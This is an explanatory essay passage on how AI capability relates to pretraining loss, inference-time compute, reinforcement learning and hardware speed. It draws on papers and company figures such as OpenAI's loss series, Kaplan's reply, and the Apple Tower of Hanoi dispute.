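Their own method, a neural network trained on the records of other models' training, had an error of 1.99 points. It uses the first fifth of a training run to predict the rest, based on the task scores so far and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to 256,000 words of ordinary text. It also picked the better of two competing models about 77% of the time.

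The researchers also built two reduced versions of the predictor. One used only the earlier task scores, and the other added the average probability assigned to the text, which is close to what loss measures. The version without the average did better on eight of the ten main benchmarks, although the detailed list of probabilities did improve the full predictor. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict particular abilities from a single loss figure.

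The evidence comes from fairly small models, with at most 12 billion parameters. The method works only if scores have begun to change during the first fifth of training, so it is of little use for predicting an ability that nobody has seen yet.

A model's average loss can be low even when its answer is wrong, because a single token may decide whether the answer is right. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved an extreme version of this for a broad class of transformers. If such a model can confidently copy a string of zeros of any length, then for long enough strings there must be another string that it copies wrongly with a loss close to zero. In their experiments, the other string was the same row of zeros with a one at the end. If a model copies 999 digits with near certainty and gives the correct last digit a probability of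 1%, its average loss is only about 0.005, but the copy is wrong.

Loss also depends on a model's confidence, so a more accurate model can have a higher loss. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and always assigns 70% probability to its answer, has a loss of 0.61. A model that is right 80% of the time but always assigns 99% probability to its answer has a loss of 0.93, because its mistakes are so overconfident.

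### How small gains compound

The five-digit sum is a short example of a general problem. Most useful work consists of many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil all of it. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$, and the length at which the chance of success is one half is

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

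At $p = 0.99$ this is about 69 steps, and at $p = 0.999$ about 693. Accuracy on a test of single steps would rise by less than one percentage point, as if the technology had nearly stopped improving, even though the model can now finish tasks ten times longer. Each further tenfold cut in the error rate multiplies the length of those tasks by ten again.

The $p$ here differs from the probability in the loss. Several tokens may be equally acceptable, so a model that typically gives the next token a probability of 47% is not wrong 53% of the time. Lower loss tends to go with more reliable steps, but no formula converts one into the other.

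Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested the idea in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). To measure only whether models can carry out a long procedure, they supplied the knowledge and the plan. Each model received a dictionary pairing words with numbers. In every round it received some of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Even fairly small models could do one round perfectly, but larger models kept the total right for many more rounds, an advantage that a test of single rounds would not have shown.

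Accuracy per round also fell as the task went on, which violates the formula's main assumption that accuracy stays constant. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier rounds to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Models made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. This was true of larger models too, but models trained to reason before answering were largely unaffected. When earlier errors make later ones more likely, $p^n$ overestimates success on long tasks.

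It can also be too pessimistic. If a model makes mistakes on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1%. Learning to check its work can therefore extend the length of the tasks it can complete as much as making fewer mistakes.

METR's time horizons provide a rough check of the formula on real work. If every step had the same independent chance of failing, the task length for 50% success would be 3.1 times the length for 80% success, whatever the value of $p$ (the ratio is $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.8$). Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio of four to six, so success rates fall more gradually with task length than the formula predicts. This would happen if some long tasks were easy for a model and some short ones hard, or if models recovered from some of their errors.

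A more important limit is that compounding assumes the model can do every step at least sometimes. If a proof needs an idea the model can't reach, $p$ for that step is nearly zero, and the proof will almost always fail however reliable the other steps are. The formula explains how a model comes to finish longer tasks of a familiar kind, but it is much less useful for explaining how a model would come to do something that people never could.

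### OpenAI's loss series

The best public evidence on loss and ability in leading models comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. It gives OpenAI's internal figures for the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of its base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures this on data from its internal codebase that it keeps out of training.

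| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of written reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | further transformative abilities, kind unknown |

The probability a model assigns to the correct token, calculated from its loss, is only ten percentage points higher for models that can do research mathematics than for the first ChatGPT. But small differences compound. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a fall in loss of 0.23 per token makes the correct passage about ten billion times more probable ($e^{23}$).

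Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, and that later steps such as prompting and reinforcement learning draw them out. On this view, loss measures a model's underlying intelligence and stays informative as benchmarks become less useful. He recalls that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and that solutions came in quick succession once it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks a similarly rapid series of discoveries in pretraining methods could come as soon as 2027. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they can monitor their models better.

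Pachocki acknowledges that loss has weaknesses as a measure. Laboratories use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses progress made outside pretraining, above all chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases ability without lowering loss. Nobody knows how low loss can go, and Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach that limit, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. He adds in a footnote that code is a poor guide to the general ability of models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on.

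The compute needed for further progress depends heavily on the unknown floor. Suppose, for illustration, that the replicated Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 applies to this code. If the floor is 0.3, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 5 times the compute. If the floor is 0.6, it takes about 40 times. The published figures are consistent with either floor.

Pachocki also concedes that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted where on the axis each ability would fall. The labels in the table describe abilities observed after OpenAI had built the models. The prediction for 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't specify an ability, so almost any impressive result would confirm it.

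### Similar loss, very different ability

Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. By Lee's figures, GPT-5.2's time horizon was about 6 hours, 90 times GPT-4's 4 minutes, though the loss hardly changed.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and set both companies' losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures for four of OpenAI's models:

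| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The models o1 and o3 reason in writing before they answer. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's lead over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

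Pretraining still appears to help, though. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the fairer pair for judging the effect of lower loss, because both answer without reasoning at length first. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. By Epoch's conversion for its index, 10 points is about two doublings of the time horizon. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points, or more than four doublings, with almost no change in loss. Two pairs of models are too few to establish the relative value of the two methods, especially since OpenAI's other training techniques also improved between releases.

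Pachocki could reply that reinforcement learning only brought out abilities the base model already had. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because a defender of this view can say that any ability gained later at constant loss was "latent". The reply also makes loss less useful as a warning sign. If a base model with GPT-4's loss already had the potential for a six-hour time horizon, nobody could have known this from the loss in 2023.

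The timing of the mathematics results also doesn't show that lower loss caused them. OpenAI was improving its reinforcement learning, its data and its use of reasoning over the same years, and any two things that improve over time will correlate. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of events but asks how much of the correlation comes simply from both improving over time. Du and colleagues come closer to a causal test because they kept the training text fixed, though their models were much smaller. A proper test at the frontier would give identical further training to base models with different losses and compare the results.

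### Whether the shape of the curve is real

METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series, leaving out an unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. Getting from 0.76 to Pachocki's next window would take about three years at the older rate and five or six months at the newer one.

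Toby Ord, whose criticism of scaling laws was about the same kind of chart, suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz reports this suspicion but doubts it is right. He also notes that OpenAI admitted using only a small amount of held-out data.

The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is one possible source of distortion. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the graph may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token covers more of the code, so the loss per token rises by about 5%, from 0.91 to 0.96 for example, even though the model predicts the code equally well. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models from five families on encyclopedia text and found that differences between tokenizers could shift perplexity by up to 21.6%. On the logarithmic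 scale this is about 0.2, nearly as much as the whole fall from GPT-3.5 to the mathematics results.

Two tokenizers from one company probably differ by less than that. A change of tokenizer in 2024 could explain why the curve was so flat between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not why it steepened in 2026. Explaining that would take another change of tokenizer, or something else that happened around then.

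A shift in training data is a better candidate. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's codebase better without necessarily improving at anything else, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) lists the share of code in the training mixture among the things developers still adjust. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares models by benchmark score instead of loss. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data had reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7.

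*Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that models score higher when the words in their training text resemble the words in the benchmark. Good training data may therefore be good partly because it resembles the test.

Other companies' figures offer some support for OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss also fell over time, on its own measure. Microsoft, which has access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokenizer, reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The recent fall in loss is therefore probably real, but its steepness is less certain because it depends on a handful of models and one company's code.

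### The pause in pretraining gains and its end

The flat part of OpenAI's curve matches what people in the industry were saying at the time. Late in 2024, reports from inside OpenAI described a new model, code-named Orion, that improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* cited these reports and a remark by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. It concluded that machine intelligence was levelling off below that of human experts.

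OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users found it disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 by Epoch's estimate, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last.

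Kaplan's figures help explain the disappointment with GPT-4.5. It scored well above GPT-4o, so more pretraining had helped. But o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, scored higher still, even though its base model had the same loss as GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning produced the larger gain for less money, and Transformer reported that for a time it gave gains comparable to those from pretraining at a tiny fraction of the cost.

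Chips were also short. The next hundredfold step would have taken about $10^{27}$ FLOP. By You's estimate, OpenAI had some 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed around half of them for three months, while customers and experiments needed them too. A company could have waited for these reasons even if pretraining still worked. You's forecast was that no new run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would appear before 2027.

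The gains returned sooner than that. Mowshowitz dates the change to GPT-5.3 and calls the fall in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. Pachocki attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The essay's forecast of a ceiling below expert level was wrong. Its observation about pretraining stayed accurate for a little over a year, until the pause in gains ended.

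It is harder to say how much compute the recovery took. Raschka complains that OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis instead of training compute, so readers cannot work out how much each unit of compute helped. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute, many of them far less. GPT-4 used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ by Ord's figures, so most of these models had less than five times its compute. The number of training operations can account for only a small part of the difference in ability between these models and GPT-4.

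## What more thinking per problem buys

A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, but the amount of computation it uses for each answer can vary enormously. A model of Chinchilla's size performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes roughly $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP. About 400 million answers of that length would use as much compute as Chinchilla's training run.

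A model can use inference compute to write a longer chain of thought, make many separate attempts at the same problem, or search through possible steps.

### Longer chains of thought

A language model does a nearly fixed amount of computation per token, so it can only do more by writing more tokens. Any intermediate result it writes becomes part of the text it reads when producing the next token, much as a person doing long division on paper works from the steps already written down.

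OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first model trained to work this way. On AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. Two charts plotted o1's accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale, one for the compute used in reinforcement learning and one for the compute used while thinking. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line in both.

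In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from the thinking chart that scores rise from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the compute. That is 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase, so every further 10 points takes a little more than twice the compute. Ord found a similar slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people. Some models level off below 80% on some tests, and all must flatten eventually because no score can exceed 100%.

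### Many attempts and a way to choose

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it will produce different answers if someone gives it the same problem repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q$ at 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one right answer, and fifty give 92%.

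For a single problem, this curve climbs and levels off quickly. A test with problems of very different difficulty stretches it out. Take an invented test of four problems, which a model solves on 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of its attempts:

| Attempts per problem | Expected share solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

From ten attempts onwards, each tenfold increase adds roughly 25 points because it allows about one more problem to be solved. Repetition alone can therefore produce a straight line on a logarithmic axis, even if no single attempt gets better.

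Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found such lines in real models, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of repairs to real software projects, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the problems in one attempt and 56% in 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. With repeated attempts, Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems. But repetition can't help when $q$ is zero or close to it. On a set of competitive programming problems, no Pythia model solved anything in 10,000 attempts.

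These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which is only useful if someone can tell which attempt that was. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs, and test suites usually can for software. For mathematics problems with no automatic checker, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and using a second model to score the attempts. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best selection method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

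Voting fails when a model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If it gives the wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, more votes make the wrong choice more certain. A better checker might have picked the right answer more often from the same attempts, since over 90% of the correct answers that the team read by hand rested on sound reasoning.

Choosing well also helped a lot when OpenAI ran a version of o1 on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. With 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points when software picked the most promising programs, and would have averaged 156 if the programs had been picked at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without any such selection, because the contest's own judging showed which programs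 worked.

Software tests are sometimes wrong too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results for the same program, and that the tests for 35 of 122 programming-contest problems rejected solutions listed as correct.

### Tree search, and what it can replace

Tree search evaluates partial solutions, so it can drop a bad one before finishing it. The best-studied example is AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and returns an estimate of who is winning and a probability for each possible move. The search follows the likelier moves several turns ahead, evaluates the resulting positions, and picks the move that comes out best. During training, AlphaZero adjusts the network towards the search's choices, so later searches start with better guesses.

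In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones used this method to compare training with thinking time. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three.

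Jones points out that a much simpler game gives the same odds: each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time. Hex programs may in effect be sampling from a pool of strategies, though Jones says the match could be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

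Jones then varied the size of the search at play time, from 1 position to 512. With ten times more training compute, a network could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search. The extra training uses nine times the original training compute, so it reduces total compute only if the search across all the network's games would otherwise have used more than about 9.6 times the original training compute. Extra training is therefore attractive for a model with a billion users, while more search makes more sense for a single hard problem.

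Unlike most problems, Hex has rules that specify every legal move and who won, and a limit of perfect play beyond which extra search is useless. A half-finished proof or business plan is much harder to score than a game of Hex, which limits what tree search can do for language models.

### How reinforcement learning makes long thinking useful

A base model does not necessarily make good use of a larger token allowance, but reinforcement learning teaches it to. In a typical set-up, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The program then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every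 adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Models can learn to reason without being told how. OpenAI reports that o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try a different approach when one wasn't working. Ord estimates that most of the benefit of this training comes from making longer reasoning worthwhile. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably developed from. It was only slightly better at the same number of tokens, and most of its lead came from being able to use about 30 times as many tokens productively.

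Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how the returns to this kind of training scale. Their experiments took over 400,000 GPU-hours (an hour's work by one AI chip), mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters learning mathematics. The share of held-out problems that the model solved, $R_C$, followed an S-curve in training compute $C$:

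$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the share solved at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve. For the team's own training recipe, $B$ was about 2 in one set of experiments. At that value, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes nine times the compute. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the team's largest run, the formula closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

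The best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, far short of solving everything, but the ceiling depends on the model and how developers train it. Calculating the network's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Letting the model think for up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Larger models and longer thinking therefore increase what reinforcement learning can achieve, so a plateau in one run is weak evidence of the method's limits. Developers also have to decide how much compute to use for generating attempts, which is the subject of *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026).

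Ord thinks the returns on more reinforcement learning are poor compared with those on thinking longer. On OpenAI's charts, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%, half the slope of the chart for thinking longer. Matching a 100-fold increase in thinking would therefore take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later model o3 fits this pattern. It had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score.

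Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile when it took up a tiny share of the training budget, because going from 1% of pretraining compute to 10% raises the total by less than a tenth. Once the two are equal, as a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested they were for its model Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* similarly forecast in 2025 that reasoning training would soon catch up with total training compute and could then grow only about fourfold a year.

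Ord estimates that a boost as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. This assumes that 100 times more pretraining is worth 1,000 times more thinking, a figure he draws partly from Jones. But Jones found that 10 times more training was worth 15 times more thinking, so 100 times more would be worth only 225 times more, which would reduce the million to about 50,000. Jones's result also comes from a board game, so it is weak evidence about language models whichever figure is used.

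Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also casts doubt on the 10,000-fold figure. The figure depends on slopes estimated from a few data points, and better methods can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as a common older one. In November 2025, Ord raised the broader worry that developers might be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence. That worry also depended on the assumption that pretraining had stalled, but gains from pretraining returned within months.

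### When more thinking makes answers worse

More reasoning can make a model less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,500 simple questions containing irrelevant information and varied how long models reasoned about them. One prompt says you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of the questions right with little or no reasoning, but 85 to 90% right with a lot. Its reasoning would turn to the irrelevant numbers, come close to the simple answer, and then go off track again. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek's R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest.

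Comparing short answers with long ones can mislead, because confusion can make a model write more. The researchers therefore also instructed models to think for longer. Opus 4 still got worse at counting fruit, so the extra reasoning did harm it there. But OpenAI's o3-mini did better on logic puzzles when told to think more, even though, without that instruction, its longest answers were less accurate than its shortest.

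The harm seems confined to fairly special conditions. Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke it, and accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests stayed high however long the models reasoned. When models predicted students' grades, longer reasoning led some to rely more on plausible but irrelevant clues, but a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this.

### The dispute over hard puzzles

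In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported a more serious failure. The team tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks has $2^n-1$ moves.

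Models without long reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles, while reasoning helped on medium ones. Every model scored close to zero on hard puzzles. As puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote fewer tokens, even though they had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the solution method didn't help. The team concluded that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

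In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiments. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, a flaw that *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also noted. Long lists of moves could also exceed the output limit, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program to solve a 15-disk tower, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials.

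Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible puzzles and answered the other objections. The output limit can't explain most of the failures. At Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 of the 64,000 tokens allowed, and models typically made their first illegal move around move 40. The models also failed at a River Crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution.

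Apple's measurements are more reliable than its interpretation of them. Compounding errors would produce the same sudden collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. With the same small error rate per move, a model that solves the puzzle with seven disks 90% of the time would solve it with eight 81% of the time, with ten 43% and with twelve 3%. The real models' errors were less regular than this (Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed earlier with 12 disks than with 10), but a sudden collapse alone doesn't show whether a model is reasoning.

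If errors per move are the problem, checking each move should solve it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system requested one move at a time, discarded suspicious responses, and kept sampling until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. Suppose each response is right 99% of the time, independently, and all wrong responses agree with one another. Requiring a lead of three votes then gives about a one-in-three chance of finishing without a mistake, and a lead of four gives 99%. However, people divided the task into steps for the system, and few valuable problems divide so neatly. *LEAD* (2026) also tests single-step prompting on the Tower of Hanoi, showing the model only the current position so that earlier mistakes in the prompt can't cause new ones.

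Later models moved the point of collapse without removing it. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four others on nine kinds of puzzle, and still found sharp drops. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives GPT-5's results on puzzles at several levels, with five instances of each:

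| Puzzle | Easy: solved (average tokens) | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tents | 5 (7,403) | 5 (13,975) | 0 (22,825) |
| Keen | 5 (5,098) | 5 (13,840) | 0 (40,030) |
| Galaxies | 2 (21,186) | 0 (17,833) | 0 (5,402) |

On Galaxies puzzles, GPT-5 wrote less as the difficulty increased, a pattern Apple's team had seen in older models. On Keen puzzles, it wrote far more but still failed.

All of these models are older than GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the tables do not show the current limit. OpenAI's models have since produced major new results on open mathematics problems, which take far more than 11 correct steps, so a general barrier at the level of these puzzles seems unlikely. More plausibly, the models execute long, monotonous procedures unreliably, a problem they can often avoid by writing a program.

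### Whether the cost rises exponentially

Ord's main objection to the charts is that a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis means steady gains require exponentially more compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he calls this the signature of brute force and notes that o1's line looks much like those Brown and colleagues got from plain repetition. He guesses that o1 does better than repetition but finds little in the published data to prove it. o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI at its most expensive setting, which cost about $3,000 per task, while an untrained person would solve one of these puzzles for $3.

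Ord would count a steeper line or a higher plateau as real progress. He cites a METR chart of machine-learning research tasks on which people's scores rose faster with extra time than those of 2024 AI models. He is less impressed by moving the whole line to the left, so that every score takes, say, a third of the resources.

He is right about the shape of the curve, but the cost of reaching any given point on it keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that a fixed level of ability gets very roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini generated 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points, someone with a fixed budget gains 30 points a year for as long as prices fall tenfold a year. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate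 the ability of small, cheap models, which tend to be more brittle in real use.

It is disputed whether new abilities depend on rising spending. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that METR's time horizons leave out what the work costs, and he sees moderate evidence that the hourly cost is rising. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing what AI and humans cost on the same tasks. The ratio of AI cost to human cost had not risen across successive leading models, and among tasks the models completed, it was no higher for longer ones. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months. The comparison with human cost is more relevant to anyone deciding whether to use AI, though it covers only the kinds of task that METR measures.

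Cost per answer also matters less when people need the answer only once. Ord stresses that a company answering a billion routine questions pays for the thinking a billion times. A proof, a software repair or a design for a new material can justify a million times more computation, because everyone can use the result without repeating the search. Developers can also train a cheaper model on the reasoning an expensive one produced, much as AlphaZero trains its network on the results of its own searches. The new model then starts with better first guesses, so some problems that used to require long thinking require very little.

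## What faster thinking and more copies buy

Long reasoning takes time, and an answer that arrives a year late may be useless. Faster hardware shortens the wait, and running many copies of a model at once can too. Bostrom called the extreme forms of these two approaches speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence. Both are easier to picture than a mind of higher quality, and their limits are easier to calculate.

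### How fast a mind could run

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a well-known argument about speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors, the tiny switches in a computer chip, can turn on and off billions of times a second. Even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Suppose a transistor switches a billion times a second, and that doing the work of one neural firing (a spike) takes 1,000 switches one after another. Then

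$$\frac{10^9 \text{ switches per second}}{10^3 \text{ switches per spike}} = 10^6 \text{ spikes per second}$$

which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate. A mind running at that speed would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.

The argument's figure of 1,000 operations counts only those that must run one after another. Imitating a neuron may take far more in total, as critics often object, but the rest can run at the same time on separate circuits, which requires more hardware and no extra time. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their figure covers only the signal that a spike carries, and that scientists disagree about how much computation determines whether a neuron fires. They would be surprised if that took much more than 1,000 switches in a row, though even 100,000 would leave a hundredfold speed-up.

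Signals also take time to travel. In the discussion under the essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one participant proposed building a separate circuit for every connection in a network. Another replied that $10^{15}$ such circuits would cover about two square kilometres. Light can cross one kilometre only 300,000 times a second, so if every step of thought needed a signal to cross that distance, the machine would run about 3,000 times faster than a neuron. Stacking the circuits in layers would shorten the distances. The figure of 10,000 is therefore a rough guide to the physical limit for a machine laid out like a brain, and nobody yet knows how to design such a machine.

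### How fast present models run

Today's models are far from this limit. The essay explains why with the example of the A100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2020. Its clock ticks about a billion times a second, but the basic operation of a neural network, multiplying two tables of numbers, takes it at least 4.5 microseconds. To run efficiently, the chip needs about 100 microseconds per multiplication. A large language model might do 200 of these multiplications in a row for each token. At 100 microseconds each, that comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. The chip can serve many users in those 20 milliseconds, but it can't start a user's next token before finishing the current one.

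Newer chips are more powerful, but figures from September 2026 suggest a similar pace. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, roughly 10,000 of OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. If they all ran throughout, each averaged about 41 tokens a second. If some started late or spent time waiting for software, the average rate while active was higher.

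At 50 tokens to 20 words, a conversion used in the discussion of the essay, 41 tokens a second is about 16 words a second. A fast typist manages perhaps one. Even with a 2.5-times boost, which Anthropic sells for Claude Fable 5.2, the speed would be only about 40 times the typist's. Yudkowsky and Soares's figure is 250 times that.

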